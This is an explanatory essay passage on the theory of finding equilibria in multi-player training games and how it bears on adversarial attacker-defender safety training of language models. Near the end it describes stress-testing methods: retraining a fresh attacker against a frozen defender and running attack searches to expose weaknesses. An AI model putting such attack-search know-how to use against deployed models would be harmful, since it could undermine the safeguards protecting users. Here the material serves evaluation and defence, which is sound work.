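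Until recently, methods that relied only on this condition needed a number of steps polynomial in 1/ε. *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Variational Inequalities under the Minty Condition* gives the first such method that runs in time polynomial in log(1/ε) and the number of parameters. The algorithm keeps an ellipsoid that contains every possible z*. If the centre isn't an approximate balance, the algorithm takes a descent step from it and uses the value of ξ at the new point to decide which part of the ellipsoid to discard. The value of ξ at the centre isn't enough to decide this, for much the same reason that plain gradient steps fail on xy.

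Even for two players with concave payoffs, deciding whether a game satisfies the Minty condition is coNP-complete, or as hard as proving that a logical formula has no satisfying assignment. Developers don't have to decide this in advance, because a version of the algorithm always returns either an approximate balance or a proof that the condition fails. The proof is a probability distribution over settings. Moving from these settings towards any one fixed setting would, on average, increase the players' combined losses to first order. Finding a balance is PPAD-complete in general, and deciding whether such a distribution exists is NP-complete, but finding one or the other is easy. On a hard game, the developer may get the proof instead of a balance.

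### Contractions

A *contraction* is an update rule that shrinks the distance between any two points. As explained earlier, this property is why a small movement indicates that a point is close to a fixed point. If each round multiplies distances by at most 1 − γ, repeating the rule leads to its only fixed point. With γ = 0.01, reducing the distance to that point to 1% of its starting value takes about 460 rounds, but if γ is exponentially small, the number of rounds is exponentially large.

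For ordinary Euclidean distance, an ellipsoid method avoids this problem, using a number of evaluations proportional to the number of parameters times log(1/ε). Results for other distances came much later. *Polynomial-time computation of ℓ_p-contraction fixed points for even p* (Daskalakis, Farina and Zhang, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for distances based on the sum of the pth powers of the coordinate differences, for even integers p.

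Planning over time uses another distance, the largest error in any coordinate. In a discounted game, the update that computes each state's value from the values of later states is a contraction under this distance. *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ_∞ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026) gives the first quasi-polynomial method for finding the fixed point of such a contraction. The algorithm keeps a cube around the fixed point. In each round, it determines which face in each opposite pair it can safely move inwards, then shortens every side by an eighth. It is still open whether a polynomial-time method exists.

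### Good replies without convexity

Network losses aren't convex in the weights, so a condition that doesn't require convexity is more promising. The *two-sided Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition* requires that a player's slope be large whenever the player could gain a lot:

$$\tfrac12\|\nabla_x f\|^2 \ge \mu\big(f(x,y) - \min_{x'} f(x',y)\big), \qquad \tfrac12\|\nabla_y f\|^2 \ge \mu\big(\max_{y'} f(x,y') - f(x,y)\big).$$

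If both slopes are zero, neither player can gain even by a large move, so every stationary point is a Nash equilibrium. Gradient descent-ascent finds one if the players take turns, but it can diverge if they move at the same time.

*Hidden convexity* is one way to meet the condition. *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* (2021) studies games that are convex-concave in the players' outputs but not in the parameters that produce them. Suppose a loss is strongly convex in a network's outputs, with constant μ, and a small change to the weights can move the outputs in any direction at a rate of at least σ. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the weights is at least σ times as long as the gradient with respect to the outputs. The loss therefore satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality with constant μσ².

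The guarantee weakens as σ shrinks. If a single weight θ sets the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) of a harmful response, then changing θ moves p at a rate of p(1 − p). This rate is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.001 at p = 0.001. Because the constant depends on σ², it is about 60,000 times smaller at p = 0.001. The guarantee is therefore weakest for a model that almost never responds harmfully, which is the kind of model safety training aims to produce.

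The table gives the cost of each condition, ignoring constants. Here d is the number of parameters.

| Condition | Method | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly monotone | Plain gradient steps | (L/μ)² log(1/ε) steps |
| Monotone (including convex-concave) or Minty | Extragradient | 1/ε² steps |
| Monotone or Minty | Ellipsoid with descent steps | Polynomial in d and log(1/ε) |
| Contraction | Repeating the map | (1/γ) log(1/ε) rounds |
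| Contraction in Euclidean distance | Ellipsoid | d log(1/ε) evaluations |
| Potential game | Gradient descent on the potential | 1/ε² steps |
| Two-sided Polyak–Łojasiewicz | Alternating descent-ascent | (L/μ)³ log(1/ε) steps |
| Hidden strong convexity | Alternating descent-ascent | The same, with μσ² in place of μ |

### Buying monotonicity with a penalty

*Regularisation* can make a game meet these conditions by adding a penalty to each player's loss, but it also moves the balance. In the quadratic example, adding ½τx² to one player's loss and ½τy² to the other's raises a to a + τ. More generally, penalising every player's squared distance from a fixed anchor makes any smooth game monotone once τ reaches L, because the slopes can't change fast enough to outweigh the penalty.

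If the game is already monotone, the price can be small. In the game xy, suppose a penalty pulls the players towards (1, 0). The balance moves from the origin to a point at distance τ/√(1 + τ²), and plain gradient steps now converge to it. With the best constant step size for each penalty, the trade looks like this:

| Penalty τ | How far the balance moves | Steps to get 100 times closer to it |
|---|---|---|
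| 1 | 0.71 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 926 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | About 92,000 |

Making the error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many steps. Extragradient took 33 steps without a penalty, so switching to that method is better here than adding a penalty to the game.

When the game isn't monotone, the penalty can remove good balances and leave only a bad one. The quadratic example with a = 1 and b = c = 3 becomes monotone at τ = 2. If the penalty pulls towards the origin, any larger τ leaves the origin as the only balance. Each player's original loss is 0 there, compared with −2.5 at each of the two balances the penalty removed.

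If the permitted region has diameter D, a penalty of strength τ can leave a slope of up to τD in the original losses. Keeping this slope within ε requires τ to be at most ε/D, but forcing monotonicity may require τ = L. With L = D = 1 and ε = 0.01, the penalty needed for monotonicity can be a hundred times too strong. Some gap like this is unavoidable, because a weak penalty that always worked would give a fast method for PPAD-hard games.

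Contractions show the same pattern. Mixing a map with a fixed point x₀ gives

$$F_\gamma(x) = (1-\gamma)F(x) + \gamma x_0.$$

If F never increases distances, F_γ is a contraction. Daskalakis and colleagues note that its approximate fixed points are also approximate fixed points of F, with at most γD added to the error, where D is the diameter of the region. But if F can double distances, γ has to be more than ½ to make F_γ a contraction, and the added error can be half the diameter.

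Language-model training usually relies on a KL penalty instead. A short calculation shows that a KL penalty of strength ½ makes any two-player game monotone if the payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and each player sets its probabilities directly. That is a heavy penalty: if the reference policy is uniform over 1,000 responses, and one response earns 1 while the others earn 0, the best policy under the penalty gives the good response only 0.7% of the time.

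Cen, Wei and Chi (2021), in *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization*, quantify the trade for zero-sum games with a payoff table. They reward each player for randomising, with strength τ, and apply extragradient steps to the payoffs. To bring the players' combined possible gain from switching below ε, they set

$$\tau = \frac{\varepsilon/4}{\ln n_1 + \ln n_2},$$

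where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of options. The number of steps then grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε. With 1,000 options each and payoffs between 0 and 1, their bound comes to about 14,000 steps for ε = 0.1, and low-regret learning needs only about 1,400. At ε = 0.001 the order reverses, with about 2.4 million steps against 14 million. The extragradient bound also covers the final pair of policies.

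If a game has a potential, regularisation preserves it. According to *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Methods for Potential Games* (2022), rewarding every player for randomising just adds the same rewards to the potential. For games with neither a potential nor a zero-sum structure, *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion* (2024) changes the goal. It seeks a balance between players who are averse to risk and respond imperfectly to their payoffs. That balance may be far from an equilibrium of the original game, so developers who adopt it as a target should decide whether they want it for its own sake.

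### Do large networks meet any of these conditions?

Monotonicity and the Minty condition almost certainly fail across the full range of a network's weights. This is an inference from the definitions. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change what the network computes. So if a setting z* satisfies the Minty condition, the setting with those units swapped does too. The points that satisfy the condition form a convex set, so the average over all orderings of the units also satisfies it, and in that average every unit in the layer has the same weights. Any point that satisfies the condition is also a best reply for each player. The condition could therefore hold only if a layer of identical units were as good as any other layer. That isn't true of any useful language model, because a layer of identical units can do little more than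 a single unit.

The argument doesn't rule out a well-behaved region around one solution, or the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which allows many separate solutions. The best theoretical evidence for networks combines the two. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025) prove in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* that alternating descent-ascent converges to a Nash equilibrium, with high probability, when each player is a sufficiently wide network with one hidden layer. Random initial weights give a σ safely above zero, and σ stays safely above zero within some distance of the starting point. They show that the whole training path is shorter than that distance, so the weights never leave this region.

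The required width is on the order of n³/d_in for n training examples with d_in input features, up to a factor that depends on the loss. That is about 10 million hidden units for 1,000 examples with 100 features, and about 10¹⁵ for a million examples with 1,000 features. The theorem also assumes that an equilibrium exists and that the loss is strongly convex in each player's outputs, apart from a simple product term that couples them. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis acknowledge that practical networks are usually deep, with layers of fixed width. They also note that a network this wide starts fairly close to equilibrium, so the theorem is of little help in understanding training that has to change a model a lot.

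For language models, the evidence concerns methods more than conditions. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) applies the extragradient method to preference games with a KL penalty of strength β. When every response has its own parameter, the final policy converges to the regularised equilibrium, with the error multiplied by about 1 − ηβ at each step, where η is the step size. Coming within ε of an equilibrium of the original game takes on the order of 1/ε steps. For a given step size, noise in the gradients leaves an error proportional to 1/β², so a penalty ten times weaker can make that error a hundred times larger. In the paper's language-model experiments, EGPO beat the baselines in head-to-head comparisons after the same number of passes through the data.

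That result is a good reason to try extragradient steps, but it doesn't show that the game is monotone in the network's weights. A developer could look for more direct evidence by saving checkpoints during a run. If z* is the final model and w is an earlier checkpoint, ξ(w)·(w − z*) is positive when a small gradient step from w would move towards the final model and negative when it would move away. Positive values at every checkpoint would show that this run went through a region where a balance is easy to find, though a run from different initial weights might not.

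## What a worst-case hardness proof says about real training

A hardness theorem applies to an infinite family of problems rather than to a single training run that developers can test. No single game can be PPAD-hard, because for any one game there is a trivial program that prints an equilibrium, though finding that program can be hard. The theorem rules out a fast method that works for the whole family, but it doesn't settle how hard it is to find equilibria for the few games that developers care about.

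### If a laptop can't find it

On the pessimistic reading, an equilibrium that no efficient method can find is a poor target for training and a poor prediction of where training will end up. *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)* (Budish, Gao and colleagues, 2023) quotes the computer scientist Kamal Jain's version of this argument, "if your laptop cannot find it then neither can the market". Papadimitriou makes the same argument about economies in The Week's *Could economics benefit from computer science thinking?* The argument applies even better to AI training than to markets, because a training run is a computer program. A developer who relies on a property of the equilibrium, such as the safety of a self-play defender, needs some reason to think that training will reach it.

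Biggar and colleagues argue that none of the dozens of learning rules proposed over seven decades is both easy to compute at each step and guaranteed to converge in every game. They are answering economists, who often reply that players will eventually reach an equilibrium. Even the rule at the start of Nash's 1950 existence proof can cycle. Existing convergence proofs mostly cover special classes, such as potential games and two-player zero-sum games.

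Another obstacle doesn't depend on PPAD. *Computing Equilibria* (Roughgarden, 2009) describes a theorem by Sergiu Hart and Yishay Mansour about players who know only their own payoffs. In the worst case, any learning process takes time exponential in the number of players to reach a Nash equilibrium, because the players must exchange so much information about payoffs that faster computers wouldn't help. The theorem would apply to competing companies whose systems learn from one another's behaviour, though with only a few companies the bound is small.

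All of this counts against a promise that training will always reach a balance. It says much less about whether a particular run will.

### Games made of logic gates

The optimistic reading starts from the structure of the hard games. Roughgarden describes one component, which multiplies two probabilities. Players a, b, c and d each choose 0 or 1, and a and b choose 1 with probabilities p and q. Player c earns 1 by choosing 0 when a and b both choose 1, or by choosing 1 when d does. Player d earns 1 if its choice differs from c's.

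If d chose 1 with probability above pq, c would always choose 1, and d would then switch to 0. If the probability were below pq, c would always choose 0, and d would switch to 1. At equilibrium, d must therefore choose 1 with probability exactly pq. The classic hardness proof connects many such components so that the game computes a whole circuit describing an End-of-the-Line path, which nobody does when designing a helpfulness score.

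That is a fair point, but it doesn't show that training problems are easy. The contests known to be hard now include some with quadratic functions in which each variable appears in at most three terms, so a simple formula doesn't guarantee an easy problem. Neural networks can also compute logic gates, so some games between networks contain circuits. It is unknown whether training on ordinary conversations ever produces anything like them.

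Roughgarden advises identifying the structure an application has, then proving that problems with that structure are easy or hard. This has worked for two-player zero-sum games with a payoff table. Nobody has yet verified a condition that would make the problem easy for large language models, so the optimistic view that real training avoids the worst case rests on experience with training rather than a theorem.

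### What the proofs assume

PPAD-hardness is an obstacle only if PPAD differs from P. A proof that they differ would also prove that P differs from NP, because solutions to PPAD problems are easy to check and would therefore be easy to find if P equalled NP. But PPAD could equal P even if P and NP differ, so assuming that PPAD contains hard problems is riskier than assuming that NP does.

P versus NP was still open when the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow discussed it in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026). He believes that P and NP differ but doesn't expect to live to see a proof. He also points out that the answer might matter little in practice, because P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, or the two could differ while existing solvers handle the problems people care about. Whether PPAD equals P might matter little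 in practice for the same reasons.

Exponential query bounds need no such assumption, but they apply only to methods that treat the function as a black box. *Hardness of Continuous Local Search* proves both query bounds and conditional hardness for CLS, the class that captures high-precision gradient descent. Methods that can only query the function need exponentially many queries in the worst case, even if they are randomised and have unlimited computing power. For methods that can read the circuit that computes the function, the hardness proof relies on cryptographic assumptions.

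### The refutation of a related hypothesis

Some results about approximate equilibria rely on PPAD-ETH, a stronger assumption than PPAD ≠ P that is named after the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). ETH is the 1999 conjecture that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT (satisfiability with three terms in every clause) needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables.

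In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof that ETH is false, and Anthropic followed with its own paper. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm takes a number of steps that is polynomial in the length of the formula, multiplied by

$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

As n grows, this exponent eventually falls below cn for every positive c, which is all that a refutation requires.

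PPAD-ETH leaves more room. Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein (2015), in *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?*, conjectured that End-of-the-Line requires

$$2^{\tilde\Omega(n)}$$

steps, where n is the number of bits in a vertex's name and the circuits have roughly n gates. The tilde means that the exponent may be smaller than n by any fixed power of log n. A method that took 2^(n/(log n)⁵) steps would be compatible with the conjecture. The new algorithm saves less than that, so even an equal saving for End-of-the-Line wouldn't refute PPAD-ETH, as Deng and colleagues point out.

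The algorithm may not speed up End-of-the-Line. A standard translation turns the problem into a formula with about one variable per gate, and the conjecture allows slightly more than n gates. With n log n gates, for example, the new algorithm's exponent would be on the order of n √(log n) log log n, which is worse than the exponent of n for checking every vertex. This is an inference from the two running times, but Computational Complexity makes a similar point about the travelling salesman problem, where the algorithm doesn't help because translating the problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

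The speedup also begins only on inputs too large for any computer to store. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the main version of the algorithm searches exhaustively on every input with fewer than 2^(10¹⁰) variables. A version in the paper's appendix does so on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits.

Even a much larger speedup for End-of-the-Line might leave two-player games hard to approximate. Babichenko and colleagues turn a circuit problem of size n into a game with about N = 2^√n options per player. If the circuit problem took only 2^(n^0.6) steps, approximating the game's equilibrium would still take about N^((log N)^0.2) steps, which grows faster than any polynomial in N.

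Still, ETH was refuted after 27 years, which is a reason to be less confident in hypotheses about exact exponents. The hardness of gradient descent-ascent requires only PPAD ≠ P, so it doesn't depend on such a hypothesis.

### Does noise remove the hard cases?

Small random changes could make hard games easy to solve. Something similar happens in linear programming, where Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng proved that the simplex method, though slow in the worst case, is fast on average after small random changes to any problem. Their approach, *smoothed analysis*, lets an adversary choose the problem and then adds random noise to it.

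Adding small random noise to the payoffs doesn't make equilibria of two-player games easy to find. In 2006, Chen, Deng and Teng showed in *Computing Nash Equilibria* that no method finds them in smoothed polynomial time unless randomised algorithms can solve every PPAD problem in polynomial time. If the noise changes each payoff by at most σ, a player's gain from switching strategies changes by at most 2σ, so an exact equilibrium of the noisy game is a 2σ-approximate equilibrium of the original. With σ = 0.005, the tolerance is 0.01. A method that was fast on noisy games would therefore quickly find approximate equilibria of the original games, and finding those is PPAD-hard when the tolerance shrinks polynomially with the size of the game.

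This argument doesn't work for noise of a fixed size, because a quasi-polynomial search can find equilibria at any fixed tolerance. But *Smoothed Complexity of 2-player Nash Equilibria* (2020) proves by a different argument that the problem stays PPAD-hard, under a randomised reduction, even when the noise has a small constant size. So noise in human ratings would not, on its own, make every game easy.

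Imre Bárány, Santosh Vempala and Adrian Vetta gave a method that solves two-player games with entirely random payoffs in expected polynomial time. Roughgarden warns against reading too much into such results, because under the usual definitions a random game has probability zero of belonging to many of the structured classes that people study. Two training objectives that score the same responses are related in ways that random payoffs are not.

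### Hard instances on demand

Cryptography provides evidence that hard cases are common enough to matter. A problem is *hard on average* if someone can quickly generate instances that no efficient method usually solves. Researchers first showed this for PPAD by assuming that programs can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn how they work. Later proofs used assumptions closer to those behind public-key encryption, though several require the underlying problem to resist attacks that take nearly exponential time.

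*TFNP in the Random Oracle Model* (Fleming, Göös and colleagues, November 2026) proves that PPAD and CLS are hard on average. The proof needs no unproved assumption, but it applies to an idealised setting where everyone can query a *random oracle*, a function whose outputs are independent and random. For each class, an efficient sampler uses the oracle to generate problems, and any solver that makes only polynomially many queries succeeds with negligible probability.

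Real computers use concrete hash functions instead of random oracles, and a solver can read their code. Fleming and colleagues leave open whether a well-studied cryptographic assumption could replace the oracle. Their theorem makes it more plausible that PPAD contains problems that are hard in typical cases, but someone still has to generate those problems deliberately. Training objectives come from human ratings and reward models, and there is no evidence that they resemble the problems the sampler generates.

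### Large games that people have solved

Course allocation is a good practical test because the general problem is PPAD-complete. Each student gets a nearly equal budget of artificial money, and the software looks for prices at which demand for each course fits the number of places. The previous commercial system took about a day on many powerful cloud servers. Budish and colleagues solved the largest real problems they had in under an hour on an ordinary laptop. In one comparison, their method matched supply and demand exactly in less than a minute, while the older system hadn't converged after four hours.

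The software raises the price of oversubscribed courses and lowers the price of undersubscribed ones. At each step, it also looks for tiny changes to students' budgets that would remove the remaining mismatch between demand and seats. That search is NP-hard in general, but it ran quickly on these problems.

Experiments on random data had misleadingly suggested mixing full price updates with changes to one course at a time. On real student preferences, changing all the prices together was much faster, even when this temporarily made the mismatch worse. This supports Roughgarden's warning about random games and is a reason not to judge training methods only on artificial examples.

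Budish and colleagues suggest that many other markets may be easier than the worst case. Their evidence comes from only a few schools, and running times varied greatly among them. Two of the researchers are founding directors of the company that sells the software and supplied the data. But the speedup on a PPAD-complete problem is large enough to show that worst-case hardness can be a poor predictor of running time in practice.

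Success at two-player poker is limited evidence that PPAD-hard problems can be solved in practice. Two-player poker is zero-sum, so finding an equilibrium takes time polynomial in the size of the game. The main challenge was the game's size. In 2015, Michael Bowling and colleagues essentially solved two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about 3 × 10¹⁴ distinct decision points. Even an opponent who knew their program's strategy perfectly could win less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand on average.

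Six-player poker doesn't have that advantage. In 2019, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program Pluribus beat professionals by nearly five big blinds per 100 hands over 10,000 hands. Nobody showed that Pluribus was close to a Nash equilibrium, and it didn't need to be close to one to win. Similarly, a chatbot can be useful and fairly safe without being at any equilibrium, as long as its safety case doesn't assume one.

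### What a developer can check on one run

Testing a proposed balance is often much easier than finding one. In a two-player game with a payoff table and n options per player, a computer only needs to compare each player's current payoff with what that player would get from each of the n options. A language model has too many possible responses to compare them all, so a developer needs indirect tests.

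The check that takes the least compute is the *residual*, which measures how far one update would move the players. It can reveal problems that don't show in the loss curve. When gradient descent-ascent runs on the game xy, the loss keeps swinging through zero, and its average can look healthy. But the gradient's length equals the players' distance from the equilibrium, which grows at every step, so the residual grows too. A growing residual shows that the run isn't settling, but a small one doesn't show that an equilibrium is near.

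Saved checkpoints can reveal cycling. A developer can test the latest defender against attackers from throughout the run. If it fails against an old attacker that an earlier defender resisted, training has undone some of its progress and may be cycling. Evenly spaced checkpoints can miss this. On xy with step size 0.1, a full turn takes about 63 steps, so checkpoints saved at that interval would all lie in nearly the same direction from the balance, and the rotation would not show. Saving checkpoints at irregular intervals avoids this problem.

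Many standard learning rules provably fail to converge even in zero-sum games, as Milionis and colleagues note, so cycling during training isn't evidence of computational hardness. If smaller steps or the extragradient method stop the cycling, the update rule probably caused it. Otherwise, the cause could still be noisy gradients, a network that can't represent the balance, or another poor update rule.

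*Exploitability*, the amount an opponent could gain by changing its strategy, is the most informative quantity to test. The developer freezes the defender and trains a new attacker against it from scratch, which is an ordinary single-objective problem. Suppose the original attacker succeeds in 2% of attempts and the new one in 20%. If the attacker's score is its success rate, it could gain at least 0.18 by switching, so the original attacker and the defender are not at an approximate equilibrium with a tolerance of 0.05.

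A failed attack proves much less, since finding the best possible attacker can be NP-hard. Budish and colleagues faced the same problem when they looked for ways students could gain by misreporting their preferences. Their search program adjusted one course rating at a time, using as few as five simulated allocations to screen each change. They then tested every promising change at least 100 times. At two of three schools, the program found few or no profitable misreports. At the third, it found a simple and effective one that the researchers had not predicted in over a year of work. After they added a stricter fairness rule, profitable misreports became much rarer.

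They also ran the search on an older allocation system known to be open to manipulation by students, and it found profitable misreports in every case. Developers can do the same by first testing a new attacker on a model with a known weakness. If the attacker can't find that weakness, its failure against the new defender is weak evidence that the defender has none. They can also freeze the attacker and train a new defender, to see whether the original defender missed a safer or more helpful way to respond.
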